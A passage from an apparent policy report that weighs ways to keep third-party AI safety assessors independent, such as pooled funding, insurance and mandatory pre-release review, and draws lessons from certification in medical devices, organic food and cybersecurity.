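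Desai, whose firm sells assessments, wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before starting work and to undergo independent quality reviews. She also questions whether a firm that helped design a lab's controls can judge them objectively. These rules would remove some of the worst conflicts, but the lab could still choose a different assessor next time.

### Pooling the money or assigning the assessor

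Koivula and Tlaie want leading AI companies to pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The non-profit would choose and pay the assessors, rotate them between companies and give them a protected way to report interference.

A company could not then dismiss an assessor for a harsh report, but it could stop contributing to the fund. If five companies each paid $30 million and one left, the fund would lose a fifth of its budget. Its managers might choose gentler assessors to avoid this. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, provide the initial funding, which could make the fund dependent on the industry from the start. Binding contributions for several years would help, though companies would have to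 agree to them before knowing what the assessors would find.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. This is closer to the Gujarat system. Private auditors would conduct the audits, so the government wouldn't need to employ all the experts.

Participation would still be voluntary, so a lab that expected a bad report could stay out. Political pressure is another danger. The Federation itself argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. An administration that controlled the clearinghouse could assign friendly auditors to companies it liked and hostile ones to companies it didn't. Random assignment from a fixed list would make this harder, but officials would still decide who was on the list.

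### Making developers buy insurance

The AI Frontiers essay favours the compulsory liability insurance mentioned earlier. A separate post from the Institute for Law & AI, which also hosts the essay, explains why an insurer may want more safety than its client does. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, so its owner receives only part of the benefit. A company that insures the whole neighbourhood receives much more of it, and so has a stronger reason to encourage fire-resistant building.

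Several proposals apply the idea to AI. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory disaster insurance programme in which developers would pay a fee for each large training run, preferably based on the computing power used. If the fee depended only on computing power, careful and careless developers would pay the same for training runs that used the same amount of it. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes that AI companies jointly fund a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards and review incidents. Unlike the members of Responsible Care, each company would have money at stake in the others' behaviour. But the companies might share an interest in keeping the standards affordable.

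Insurance makes leniency expensive only if bad judgements lead to losses reasonably soon. A car insurer that accepts reckless drivers will face their claims within a year or two. An insurer that accepts a careless AI developer could collect premiums for decades before a catastrophe, and developers could meanwhile shop for the insurer with the fewest demands.

This remedy is also weaker when losses are too large to insure. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil gives the example of an AI disaster that killed a million people. If a policy paid at most $10 billion towards the $500 billion disaster in the earlier example, which had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, the insurer would expect to pay $10 million a year. It would therefore offer a discount of at most that much for a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would prevent $500 million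 a year in expected harm.

Insurers may also struggle to tell which clients are careful. CSIS, writing mainly about businesses that use AI, argues that insurers can't see whether the controls their clients describe exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such claims. AI insurers would probably have to hire outside assessors, but the insurers would choose them, which would remove the conflict of interest that arises when the lab chooses.

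Compulsory insurance also needs laws that make developers pay for the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work without such liability. If victims can't win in court, insurers have nothing to pay and so no reason to demand safeguards.

### Making the examination mandatory

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that review before release should be mandatory. Developers can currently submit models to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release, but they can withdraw at any time. Sexton would require an independent judgement on whether each frontier model is safe to release, and would block those that failed. Either CAISI or licensed IVOs could make that judgement, though he warns that IVOs paid by the labs could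 become "rubber stamps" if the scheme is badly designed. He also notes that the FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to decide before a launch whether to block a model.

A government examiner doesn't depend on the lab for its income, but it may have other reasons to be unfair. In June 2026 an export control order effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide, after another company found a way around its safeguards. Sexton says the order didn't follow any systematic evaluation, and that the government treated an OpenAI model with similar capabilities very differently. He takes this as a reason to replace improvised decisions with a process set out in law. Opponents could take it as a warning against giving officials more power over releases, and Sexton accepts that future administrations could abuse that power.

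The other main objection is delay, since developers release new models every few months and government reviews can take years. Sexton wants any decision to block a model to be temporary and reversible where possible. He would also raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year, because he thinks its current budget is too small to assess models systematically. Without that money, a mandatory examination could be as superficial as one from a cheap private certifier.

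## Medical devices: does legal protection draw firms into stricter review?

American medical device law already offers firms something close to the exchange Ball proposes for AI. Since 2008, a manufacturer whose device passes the most demanding federal review has been immune from many state injury claims over it, while a manufacturer whose device takes a lighter route usually isn't. If firms accept strict scrutiny to get protection from lawsuits, they should have sought the demanding review more often after 2008, especially for devices that often draw lawsuits. If firms want to stand out, the better ones should go through more review than they need to and advertise it. If firms respond to outside pressure, they should do whatever hospitals, doctors and health insurers reward. Sceptics would expect firms to take the lightest route available or avoid review altogether.

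Most medical device review is compulsory. Firms can't lawfully sell a pacemaker in the United States without going through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so we can't learn why firms volunteer by counting reviewed pacemakers. But firms still have some choices. They can market a wristband as a "wellness" product that the FDA leaves alone, design a device to resemble an older one so that it qualifies for lighter review, or join a voluntary quality programme. In Europe they can also choose which private body certifies them.

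### The routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, explains that makers of Class I devices generally only have to register their facilities. Class II devices typically need 510(k) clearance, and Class III devices generally need premarket approval. A markedly novel device starts in Class III, even if it isn't very dangerous. Since 1997 its maker has been able to ask for De Novo classification, which puts the device in Class I or II if the FDA agrees that lighter controls are enough.

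The table's fees are the standard rates that apply from October 2026, from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. The authorisation counts are for 2025, from Emergo by UL's *US FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report Medical Device Regulatory Activities*. The cost estimates are from an industry survey that Rogers cites.

| Route | What the maker has to show | FDA fee | Survey estimate of FDA-related costs | Authorised in 2025 |
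|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market | $28,653 | $24 million | 3,238 |
| De Novo classification | The device is new, but its risks are low or moderate and known controls can manage them | $191,020 | None given | 27 |
| Premarket approval | The device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical evidence | $636,732 | $75 million | 41 |

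The survey estimates are probably too high as a measure of what review alone costs. Industry associations backed the survey, and the 204 mostly early-stage firms that answered it in 2010 stood to gain from lighter review. They might also have needed some of the clinical trials anyway to persuade doctors. The fees are known exactly but matter little to a large company, which pays about $608,000 more in fees for premarket approval than for clearance. Most of the cost difference between the two routes comes from producing evidence and from delay.

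According to Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, the FDA's current goals for the total time to a decision, including the days a company spends answering questions, are 112 days for clearance and 285 for premarket approval. Neither figure includes the time a company spends on trials before it applies. The FDA missed its clearance goal for submissions from the 2024 fiscal year.

De Novo requests seem to fail fairly often. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) reports an average of 81 fee-paying requests a year from 2022 to 2024, three times the number the agency granted in 2025. The two counts cover different years, and some requests were probably still pending, but many applicants must have withdrawn or been refused.

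Premarket approval also brings closer supervision afterwards. The manufacturer must pay for periodic reports and go back to the FDA about many later changes to the device or the factory. In 2025 the agency authorised 2,210 supplements to existing approvals, about 54 for every new approval.

### Lohr and Riegel

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a woman's claims over a failed pacemaker proceed, although the device had gone through the 510(k) process. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Limits Lawsuits Against Medical Device Manufacturers* explains that federal law bars states from imposing requirements on a device that differ from or add to the FDA's. But a 510(k) only finds that a device resembles an older one, which doesn't set any FDA requirements. The Court noted that FDA staff spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) and 1,200 hours on an application for premarket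 approval.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a heart catheter that burst during an operation to open a blocked artery. This device did have premarket approval, and the Court ruled 8 to 1 for the manufacturer. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists the claims that the ruling bars, including strict liability and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing and labelling, to the extent that they would impose requirements beyond the FDA's. This is preemption, one of the strongest forms of protection described earlier.

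Injured patients can still bring "parallel" claims, which allege that the manufacturer broke FDA requirements, for instance by departing from the approved manufacturing process. Goodwin's *Medical Device Preemption After Riegel* (2009) warns manufacturers not to overlook these claims and reports that a federal judge rejected a preemption defence.

Within those limits the protection can be very generous. Goodwin also describes a case over a device that could short-circuit. The manufacturer already had approval for a corrected version, and the patient argued that this should have ended its protection for the original. The court disagreed, because the new approval didn't take away the right to sell the old version. Only the FDA could do that, after notice and a hearing. A manufacturer in this position can sell its remaining stock of the inferior version with little fear of a lawsuit over the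 design.

*Riegel* reduced lawsuits. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. They compared devices that had premarket approval with 510(k) devices that had unusually many reports of injuries and malfunctions, and found that major litigation over the approved devices fell significantly after 2008. Some litigation continued, partly because plaintiffs' lawyers started to argue that the individual device was badly made instead of badly designed.

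Their results also suggest that the protection is worth more to a firm than the damages it avoids. Major litigation lasted about seven years on average. During that time, the defendant was about 40% less likely to submit a new device in the same product category, perhaps because a redesign can look like an admission that the old design was faulty. For approved devices, this drop disappeared after *Riegel*.

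### Did more firms choose premarket approval?

*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) provides the most direct evidence. It found that after *Riegel*, approvals in high-risk product categories increased relative to those in low-risk ones, as the liability view predicts.

However, the increase could have two explanations. Some firms may have chosen premarket approval for devices that could have qualified for clearance. Others may have developed more devices that needed premarket approval anyway, because those devices had become more profitable. Only the first explanation would show that legal protection draws firms into stricter review than they have to undergo. The second would show that legal protection influences which devices firms develop, which is less useful to anyone designing a voluntary certificate.

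After the ruling, the law firm Hodgson Russ offered to help manufacturers evaluate whether to seek premarket approval or clearance for a product, so it evidently thought that some of them had a choice. But a law firm has an interest in promoting such decisions, and the FDA's classification of a device usually leaves little to decide.

A rough calculation suggests why few firms would volunteer. Rogers cites an estimate that product liability costs American device makers up to 3.8% of revenue. Suppose premarket approval removes three quarters of that, or 2.85% of revenue. By the survey's figures, approval costs $51 million more than clearance. A device would then need lifetime sales of about $1.8 billion for the protection to pay for the stricter review. If the true difference in cost were half as large, sales of about $900 million would be enough. A successful hip implant might reach that,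 but most devices wouldn't.

Rogers's main results show that firms respond strongly to the cost of review. He compared device types that the FDA had moved to a lower class between 1980 and 2015 with similar types that it had not. When a type moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140% to 315%, and entry by firms that had never submitted a device rose by 600%. These percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, puts the increase at 2.3 new devices a year, from a base of 0.5.

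Rogers reports that many 510(k) devices also had substantial legal protection in the 1990s, so a manufacturer could save most of the cost of premarket approval and keep much of its legal defence. These moves therefore don't show that firms prefer cheap review to legal protection.

Moves from Class II to Class I are a better test because they removed both the review and the defence. The number of new entrants rose by 72%, so losing the protection didn't put newcomers off. Entry by established device firms didn't change. Small firms may value protection less, since they couldn't pay a large award anyway.

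The same moves provide some of the best evidence on whether legal protection makes firms less careful. Serious injuries and other severe events declined after devices moved to Class I, mostly among larger firms, which have more to lose in court. Rogers found no detectable change in safety after a later round of deregulation, which came when the legal defence had already gone. Both results are consistent with the idea that the threat of lawsuits replaced review and kept devices at least as safe. They concern mature, fairly low-risk devices whose faults manufacturers already understood, so they may not hold for a new and dangerous technology.

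Galasso and Luo likewise found that devices introduced during and after litigation were associated with fewer deaths and injuries than earlier ones. They couldn't calculate the risk per patient because they had no data on how often doctors used each device. But they also found that firms filed more patents related to safety.

Some of the liability that manufacturers escaped may have shifted to doctors. Gentry and McMichael found that doctors changed how they treated patients with devices after *Riegel*, in a way consistent with this shift. Protecting a firm from lawsuits can give the people who use its products a reason to worry about being sued themselves.

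### Wearables at the edge of the rules

A firm that makes a fitness wristband can avoid device review if it chooses its claims carefully. Under a policy for general wellness products, the FDA doesn't enforce device requirements against low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026) points out that going straight to market can significantly change a product's cost, launch date and marketing strategy. The firm gives up any legal protection that device law might offer, but few people sue over problems such as misleading sleep scores.

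Apple went through FDA review for the electrocardiogram app on its watch. The app records the heart's electrical signal and looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Apple tested the app on about 600 people, and it correctly identified atrial fibrillation in 98.3% of the readable recordings from people who had it. The FDA granted De Novo classification in September 2018, about a month after the formal request, and Apple announced it on stage the next day.

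Apple needed the authorisation to sell the feature it wanted, because a wellness product can't claim to detect a heart condition. Apple also advertised the result, which looks like signalling, but the case is closer to a farm that must be certified to use the word "organic" than to a firm that volunteers for an examination it could skip. In 2020 Apple added a blood oxygen reading to the watch, described it as a wellness feature that wasn't for medical use, and sold it without clearance. Apple had the same brand to protect both times, but it chose review for one feature and avoided it for the other, depending on what it wanted to claim.

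Apple's advantage over its rivals didn't last long either. Once the FDA has classified a new device, competitors can get clearance by showing that their own devices are equivalent to it. Samsung and Fitbit both obtained clearance for electrocardiogram apps in 2020. The first firm spends more to get through review than those that follow, which weakens the reward for going first. Apple also couldn't count on the immunity in *Riegel*, because that case concerned premarket approval.

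Whoop, a Boston company that sells fitness wristbands, tried to keep a feature that estimated the wearer's blood pressure each day outside FDA review. In July 2025 the FDA sent it a warning letter about the feature, called Blood Pressure Insights. The National Law Review reports that the agency accused Whoop of selling it without clearance or approval, and cited the company's promise of "medical grade" insights. Whoop argued publicly that the FDA was overstepping. The company already had clearance for an electrocardiogram feature, so it knew how to get through review.

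On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its wellness policy. Qualifying products may now show values and trends and relate them to sleep, stress or recovery, as long as the manufacturer doesn't intend them for diagnosing, monitoring or managing a disease (RAPS, *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices*). According to a company blog post (Budhraja, 2026), the policy's examples of acceptable products include a wrist-worn device that estimates blood pressure with a light sensor, provided that its maker has validated the values.

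Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* describes the revision as a step back from the FDA's position on Whoop. Hardian Health's *Blood pressure, wearables, and FDA General Wellness Guidance* argues that the rules on measuring blood pressure changed less than people assume. According to Budhraja, Whoop also modified its product and labelling, after which the FDA closed its letter in June 2026.

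The dispute best supports the sceptics' view. Whoop had a product near the boundary between exempt and reviewed devices, and it argued for a wider exemption instead of submitting to review. The boundary then moved at least partly in its favour. Budhraja observes that the boundary now depends almost entirely on language, so a firm can avoid review by rewording its claims about a sensor without making the sensor more accurate.

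### Pear Therapeutics

Pear made apps that doctors prescribed for addiction and insomnia. It could have sold a general self-help app without review, but it wanted health insurers to pay for its products as they pay for drugs. In 2017 the FDA granted De Novo classification to its first product, reSET, for people with drug and alcohol problems, and later cleared two more. Pear went public in December 2021 in a deal that valued it at about $1.6 billion.

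Too few insurers paid for Pear's apps. The company took in only about $13 million in 2022, filed for bankruptcy in April 2023 and sold its assets for roughly $6 million. Its chief executive, Corey McCann, blamed insurers for refusing to cover treatments that he said worked and saved money. Insurers could reply that the FDA had judged whether the apps were safe and effective, not whether they were worth the price. Medicare, the federal programme for older Americans, had no payment category for such products.

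Pear had other problems, including heavy spending, so its bankruptcy doesn't show that authorisation was worthless. But the company had passed an examination that many applicants fail, and most of the customers it needed still wouldn't pay. A strict certificate brings in revenue only if it covers what the person paying wants to know. Pear might have done better to ask insurers, before designing its trials, what evidence they would accept.

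### The FDA's voluntary quality programme

The closest thing to truly voluntary certification in this industry is the Voluntary Improvement Program, in which outside appraisers assess how well a manufacturing site is run. The FDA's *Voluntary Improvement Program* (2023) traces it to a 2018 pilot in which sites paid for their own appraisals. About 120 sites had enrolled by the time of the FDA's webinar for manufacturers, *The Voluntary Improvement Program* (2024). The agency collected registration fees from 30,280 establishments that year, so about 0.4% were taking part.

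The rewards are modest. A newly enrolled site gets two years without routine inspections. The FDA also aims to review certain manufacturing changes to approved devices in 10 days instead of 30, so a firm can start using a better process sooner. To join, a site must have a good inspection record. It must then undergo an appraisal every year and report performance figures every quarter.

The programme asks much less of a firm than strict certification would. RAPS reports that, under the draft policy, appraisals weren't audits and didn't end in a rating or certificate. The FDA sees a summary and the performance figures, but not the detailed findings or the improvement plan, and the company decides which weaknesses to work on. In eight years of the pilot and the programme, no appraisal had found a problem serious enough to threaten a site's participation. Since only sites with good records can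 join, this may be due as much to who applied as to how hard the appraisers looked.

Few firms have joined this undemanding scheme, but 0.4% understates its reach, because participants submit about 38% of all the notices that qualify for the 10-day goal. These notices concern devices with premarket approval, whose makers have to tell the FDA about many changes. The firms that joined were evidently those with the most to gain from faster review, and some enrolled as many as 25 sites. As participants sent in more notices, the FDA's average review times grew, and it met the 10-day goal less often than it wanted to.

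The FDA's preliminary figures suggest that product recalls fell faster at enrolled sites than elsewhere. This is weak evidence that the programme works, since well-run sites are more likely both to join and to improve. Erin Keith, who presented the webinar, argued that the programme has to stay voluntary because many firms would treat a requirement as a formality. That may be right for coaching, where a firm has to admit its weaknesses to benefit, but it is less persuasive for an examination meant to catch firms that hide them.

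### PIP and its certifier

A manufacturer that wants to sell a breast implant in the European Union needs a certificate from a "notified body" rather than from a government agency. The notified body is usually a private company authorised by a national government, and the manufacturer chooses and pays it. The French firm Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, one of the German inspection companies that grew out of the voluntary boiler inspections described earlier.

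From about 2001, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its paperwork. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after surgeons noticed that an unusually high number of the implants were rupturing. By then, about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. In 2013, a French court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison for fraud.

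TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. According to a 2017 judgment of the European Court of Justice, it announced every visit in advance, never inspected PIP's business records and never had the implants tested. PIP's staff therefore had time to hide the industrial silicone, and TÜV Rheinland did not see purchase records that might have exposed it. The certifier said PIP had deceived it and that its own job was to check the firm's quality system and design documents.

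The Court held that, under the rules at the time, certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine records or test devices, but they had to act on signs that something was wrong. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

TÜV Rheinland's visits fit the sceptics' argument that certifiers save money by checking less, but the case doesn't prove that it was lenient with PIP to keep its business. A certifier with no financial interest might also have missed a deliberate fraud if it gave notice of every visit and read only what the firm showed it. FDA inspectors visited the same factory in 2000, when PIP wanted to sell saline-filled implants in the United States, and the agency sent the company a warning letter about serious manufacturing faults. PIP held its European certificate throughout, though the FDA inspectors were looking at a different product and couldn't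 have uncovered the silicone fraud.

A 2017 European regulation now requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of its products. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

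## Organic food: do buyers pay enough to attract producers?

If organic certification works as a signal, shoppers should pay more for certified food, and the extra money should attract farmers who can meet the rules at a reasonable cost but not those who can't. Certified farmers should also want to advertise their certification. The case for signalling would be weaker if farmers turned down a premium that covered their costs, if certified producers left the label off, or if conventional growers could collect the premium without changing how they farmed. There is some evidence of all three in American organic food.

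### How the word became protected

Farmers ran some of the first American organic certifiers in the 1970s. One of the earliest, according to *Eco-Labeling Strategies* (Delmas and Grant, 2008), was California Certified Organic Farmers, a non-profit that also promotes its members' produce. Each certifier wrote its own rules, and some states passed their own laws, so food labelled "organic" could come from farms with quite different practices. In many states, growers could also use the word without certification.

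Organic producers asked Congress for a national standard, and the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990 required the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to write one. A 1997 draft did not rule out genetic engineering, irradiation or sewage sludge, but the department prohibited all three after receiving more than 275,000 public comments. It issued the final rules in 2000, and the programme became fully operational in October 2002, according to Raszap Skorbiansky (2025), in *Organic Situation Report, 2025 Edition*.

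Organic farming is voluntary, but almost anyone who sells food as organic needs a certificate from a USDA-accredited certifier. The main exception is farms with organic sales of $5,000 a year or less, which must still follow the growing rules. A processed food needs at least 95% organic ingredients to be called "organic" and at least 70% to be described as "made with" them.

Certifiers can't relax the federal rules to attract clients, nor can they require more than those rules for organic certification. A farmer can therefore shop for a less thorough inspector but not for easier rules. The drawback is that a weak federal standard would have weakened every organic certificate, which is why the 1997 draft caused such alarm.

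### How a farm gets certified

A farmer must keep prohibited substances off the land for three years before the first organic harvest. The rules generally allow natural substances and forbid synthetic ones, with exceptions set out in a national list. Farmers maintain the soil with crop rotation, manure and cover crops, and control pests and weeds mainly with physical and biological methods.

The farmer then chooses a certifier, either a private body or a state agriculture department, and submits a written plan. The plan describes the fields, the seeds, every substance the farmer intends to use, and how the farm will keep organic crops separate from non-organic ones. If the plan looks acceptable, an inspector visits the farm and checks its records. The certifier then decides whether to grant certification.

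The certificate has no expiry date, but the farmer must update the plan, pay a fee and have an inspection every year. Each certifier must also test samples from at least 5% of its clients for prohibited residues every year. At that minimum rate, a farm picked at random could expect one test every 20 years. Routine residue tests can detect pesticides but not the use of synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, so the system depends heavily on honest records. The farmer also pays the certifier, which creates the usual issuer-pays conflict of interest.

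Certification fees typically range from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a year, and a federal programme has reimbursed part of them. For most farms, changing how they grow food costs far more than the certificate.

### One farm's sum

From 2011 to 2021, organic corn for animal feed sold for an average of $5.66 a bushel more than conventional corn, a premium of 125.5%, according to Raszap Skorbiansky. This implies prices of about $4.51 for conventional corn and $10.17 for organic. The table applies these prices to 100 acres. Its yields and costs are rough assumptions, which reflect that organic farmers usually harvest less, spend less on synthetic fertiliser and weedkiller, and spend more on labour, machinery and manure.

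| | Harvest (bushels) | Price per bushel | Revenue | Costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 17,000 | $4.51 | $76,700 | $60,000 | $16,700 |
| In transition | 12,000 | $4.51 | $54,100 | $70,000 | −$15,900 |
| Certified organic | 12,000 | $10.17 | $122,000 | $70,000 | $52,000 |

In each transition year the farmer makes $32,600 less than a conventional farmer, because the harvest has fallen but the price hasn't yet risen. Three such years cost about $98,000, although careful timing can limit the transition to two full harvests. Once certified, the farmer makes about $35,000 a year more than a conventional farmer, and so recovers the loss nearly three years after certification and nearly six years after starting.

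The result depends heavily on the premium. If it fell by half, the farmer would gain only about $1,400 a year from certification and would need about 70 years to recover the loss. A farmer who begins the transition can't know what the premium will be three years later. The calculation also favors organic farming because it assumes corn every year, while the rules require rotation and other crops may earn less.

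Organic feed corn has an unusually high premium. Raszap Skorbiansky reports that retail premiums range from under 10% to over 120%, and that wholesale premiums for organic apples, spinach and strawberries in San Francisco have been trending down.

### Why more farmers don't join

American sales of organic products rose 6.8% to $76.6 billion in 2025, and organic food made up 6.1% of all food sales, according to NCAT's *Organic Market Report Shows Strong Growth* (2026), which summarises trade association figures.

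American farms have responded weakly. A USDA survey found that farms' organic sales rose 28% from 2021 to a record $14.34 billion in 2025, while the number of certified operations rose only 3% and organic land fell 2% (Good (2026), in *U.S. Organic Farm Sales Reach $14.3B Even as Acreage Shrinks 2%*). Consumer prices rose by nearly a fifth over those four years, so sales grew by perhaps 8% after inflation. In 2021 organic farming used less than 1% of American cropland. Even in California, the leading organic state, an estimated 4.5% of cropland was organic in 2022 (Butterfield and Galt (2026), in *New estimates show the first decline in California’s organic share of cropland*). The state's target is 20% by 2045.

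The transition seems to be a large part of the problem. Some companies pay farmers extra for crops from land in transition, but Raszap Skorbiansky reports that only 2% of farms with no certified land received a premium of 50% for such crops, compared with 7% of farms that already had some. Farms with some certified land also accounted for 80% of the cropland in transition in 2021, probably because income from their certified fields can cover losses during the transition. Cropland in transition fell 13% between 2019 and 2021, and in 2022 the USDA announced a $300 million programme to help farmers convert. A farmer who could eventually earn back the cost of conversion may still not convert because no bank will lend enough to cover the losses.

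Other farmers lack a place to sell. Organic grain needs separate handling, and Raszap Skorbiansky says a shortage of facilities has held back production. In *What's holding organic back?*, Crawford (2026) reports that industry representatives were still complaining to Congress about infrastructure, and also reports doubts about whether the certificate is worth having. Costs can also drive certified farmers out. Organic dairy farmers have faced volatile feed prices since drought at home and the war in Ukraine disrupted supplies.

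Some growers follow organic methods but choose not to get certified. Delmas and Grant found that some California wineries do this so they can still use a prohibited input if bad weather or pests threaten the crop. A certified grower who used one would have to wait another three years before selling grapes from that land as organic. Farmers who sell directly to regular customers may also have little need for a certificate, much as eBay sellers with long records gained less from the site's badge.

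The premium does attract producers abroad. In 2025 the United States imported $552 million of organic beef from Uruguay and $276 million from Australia, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Organic Insider* (2026), a reprint of a USDA bulletin. About 20% of Uruguay's farmland was organic in 2022, and Australia had more organic land than any other country, 97% of it used for extensive grazing. Land that has already gone three years without prohibited chemicals can be certified without a waiting period, so rough pasture is easy to convert. This fits Spence's condition, since the producers who certify are those who find it easiest. But it also means buyers can pay for a truthful certificate without causing anyone to farm very differently.

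### Certified wine without the label

Delmas and Grant studied 13,426 California wines from 1,495 wineries, from the 1998 to 2005 vintages. Twenty-eight of the wineries were certified as organic or biodynamic, a related method that treats the farm as a single living system. Only 16 of those said so on their bottles, so Delmas and Grant could estimate the effects of certification and labelling separately. They used each maker's suggested retail price and controlled for grape variety, region, vintage, production volume and lasting differences between wineries. They also controlled for scores from *Wine Spectator*, a magazine whose tasters don't know who made the wine.

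Certification raised a wine's price by 13%, but adding the label lowered it by 20%. The net effect on labelled wines was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although UCLA's *For California vintners, it's not easy being green* describes them as 7% cheaper than conventional wines. The pattern came mostly from red wines from mid-priced wineries, and white wines showed no significant premium.

The label probably hurt because shoppers misunderstood it. "Organic wine" has no added sulphites, which are preservatives, so it may not keep well. "Wine made from organic grapes" can contain added sulphites, so it doesn't have this problem. In a 2006 survey of 400 Californians, 66% had heard of organic wine but only 19% knew the difference. One winemaker who had certified vineyards but left "organic" off the bottle called the word's reputation "a stigma".

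Shoppers can't be paying for a certificate they can't see, so the premium on unlabelled bottles must have another source. Delmas and Grant suggest better grapes, advice from certifiers and a better reputation within the trade. Certified wines scored 0.8 points higher in the blind tastings, though the evidence for this was fairly weak. The study couldn't separate certification from the farming practices behind it, so the wineries might have earned the same premium by farming that way without a certificate. It also included only 314 certified wines.

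Even a 13% premium may not cover the cost of growing organically. Delmas and Grant cite typical yields of 4 tons an acre for organic grapes and 5 for conventional Cabernet Sauvignon. A winery that sold a fifth fewer bottles at 13% higher prices would take in about 10% less per acre, even before paying for extra labour. Wineries that already restrict yields to improve quality would lose less.

Food shoppers generally view organic food more favourably than these wine buyers viewed organic wine, but often for selfish reasons. Delmas and Grant cite a Swedish study by Magnusson and colleagues in which shoppers cared more about taste, health and shelf life than about the environment. A certificate for protecting streams and farm workers may therefore earn a premium mainly because buyers think the food is better for them.

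### The Constant grain fraud

A high premium also rewards anyone who can fake the product. At the average prices above, a trader who passed off conventional corn as organic would gain $5.66 a bushel without dealing with the lower yields of organic farming or the transition to it.

Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, sold conventional grain as organic for years while holding real certificates. His farming company was certified to grow organic corn and soybeans in Missouri and Nebraska (Feed Strategy's *Sentences handed down to 4 in US organic fraud scheme*), and he also owned a grain brokerage in Iowa. From 2010 to 2017 he told customers that grain came from his certified fields when most of it came from conventional growers. He admitted to at least $142,433,475 in grain sales, the vast majority of them fraudulent (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa's *Owner of Northeast Iowa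 Organic Grain Brokerage Pleads Guilty to Fraudulent Sales*). Livestock farmers bought the grain as feed and sold the resulting meat, milk and eggs as organic (The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history*). In August 2019 a judge sentenced Constant to 122 months in prison, and three Nebraska farmers who had supplied the grain also went to prison.

The certificates covered the farm rather than the grain that customers were paying for. If Constant had sold only corn, at the average organic price and with the yield in the table, he would have needed nearly 15,000 acres of organic corn every year. An inspector who looked only at the fields might have found nothing wrong, but anyone who compared his sales with his certified acreage could have seen a reason to investigate.

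A stricter USDA rule that took full effect in March 2024 addresses this weakness. Most brokers, traders and importers must now be certified themselves, and every organic import needs an electronic certificate. Inspectors must trace products through the records and check that a business hasn't sold more organic goods than it could have grown or bought. Certifiers must make unannounced visits to at least 5% of their clients each year. The head of the responsible agency called the rule "the biggest update to the organic regulations since the original act in 1990", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import certificates to be required for all organic products*.

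Officials blocked 417 metric tons of imports worth $8.3 million in the first half of 2026, The Gilmer Mirror reports, so the new data helps catch some suspect shipments. But that is little compared with the beef imports alone, and could mean either that fraud is now rare or that officials still miss most of it. Checking quantities also does little to stop a grower who breaks the rules on certified land. Mark Haines, an Iowa farmer, for example, pleaded guilty in 2023 to a fraud that involved planting prohibited treated seed and hiding it from the state (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa's *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*).

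### What legal protection of the word adds

If anyone could call food organic, careless growers could use the word as easily as careful ones, and shoppers would have little reason to pay more for it. Private certifiers could still protect their seals as trademarks, but each certifier would have to build its own reputation, and shoppers would have to learn which seals to trust. Constant was convicted of wire fraud, a crime not specific to organic food, but the fixed legal meaning of "certified organic" made the case much easier to prove.

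"Regenerative", a newer term for farming that restores the soil, has no such protection. Raszap Skorbiansky describes five competing labels with different definitions. One requires organic certification first, while another is based on results such as soil health and allows synthetic products. In an Organic Trade Association survey, 47% of organic consumers considered the term important when they shop. Sellers therefore have good reason to use it whether or not their farming has changed.

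Although the law defines "organic", 40% of consumers in the same association's survey didn't know that the rules exclude genetic engineering. Some retailers and food processors have required organic producers to get a separate non-GMO certificate, so those producers pay to prove something their organic certificate already covers.

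## Cybersecurity: do customers' demands produce security or only certificates?

Companies that buy business software often ask the seller for a certificate or an auditor's report on its security. On both the pressure view and the sceptical view, sellers will get one once enough customers insist, but sceptics expect most sellers to choose the cheapest document customers will accept. The dispute is therefore about whether the demand makes data safer. AI labs sell to many of the same business customers, so this industry is a closer match for them than medical devices or organic food.

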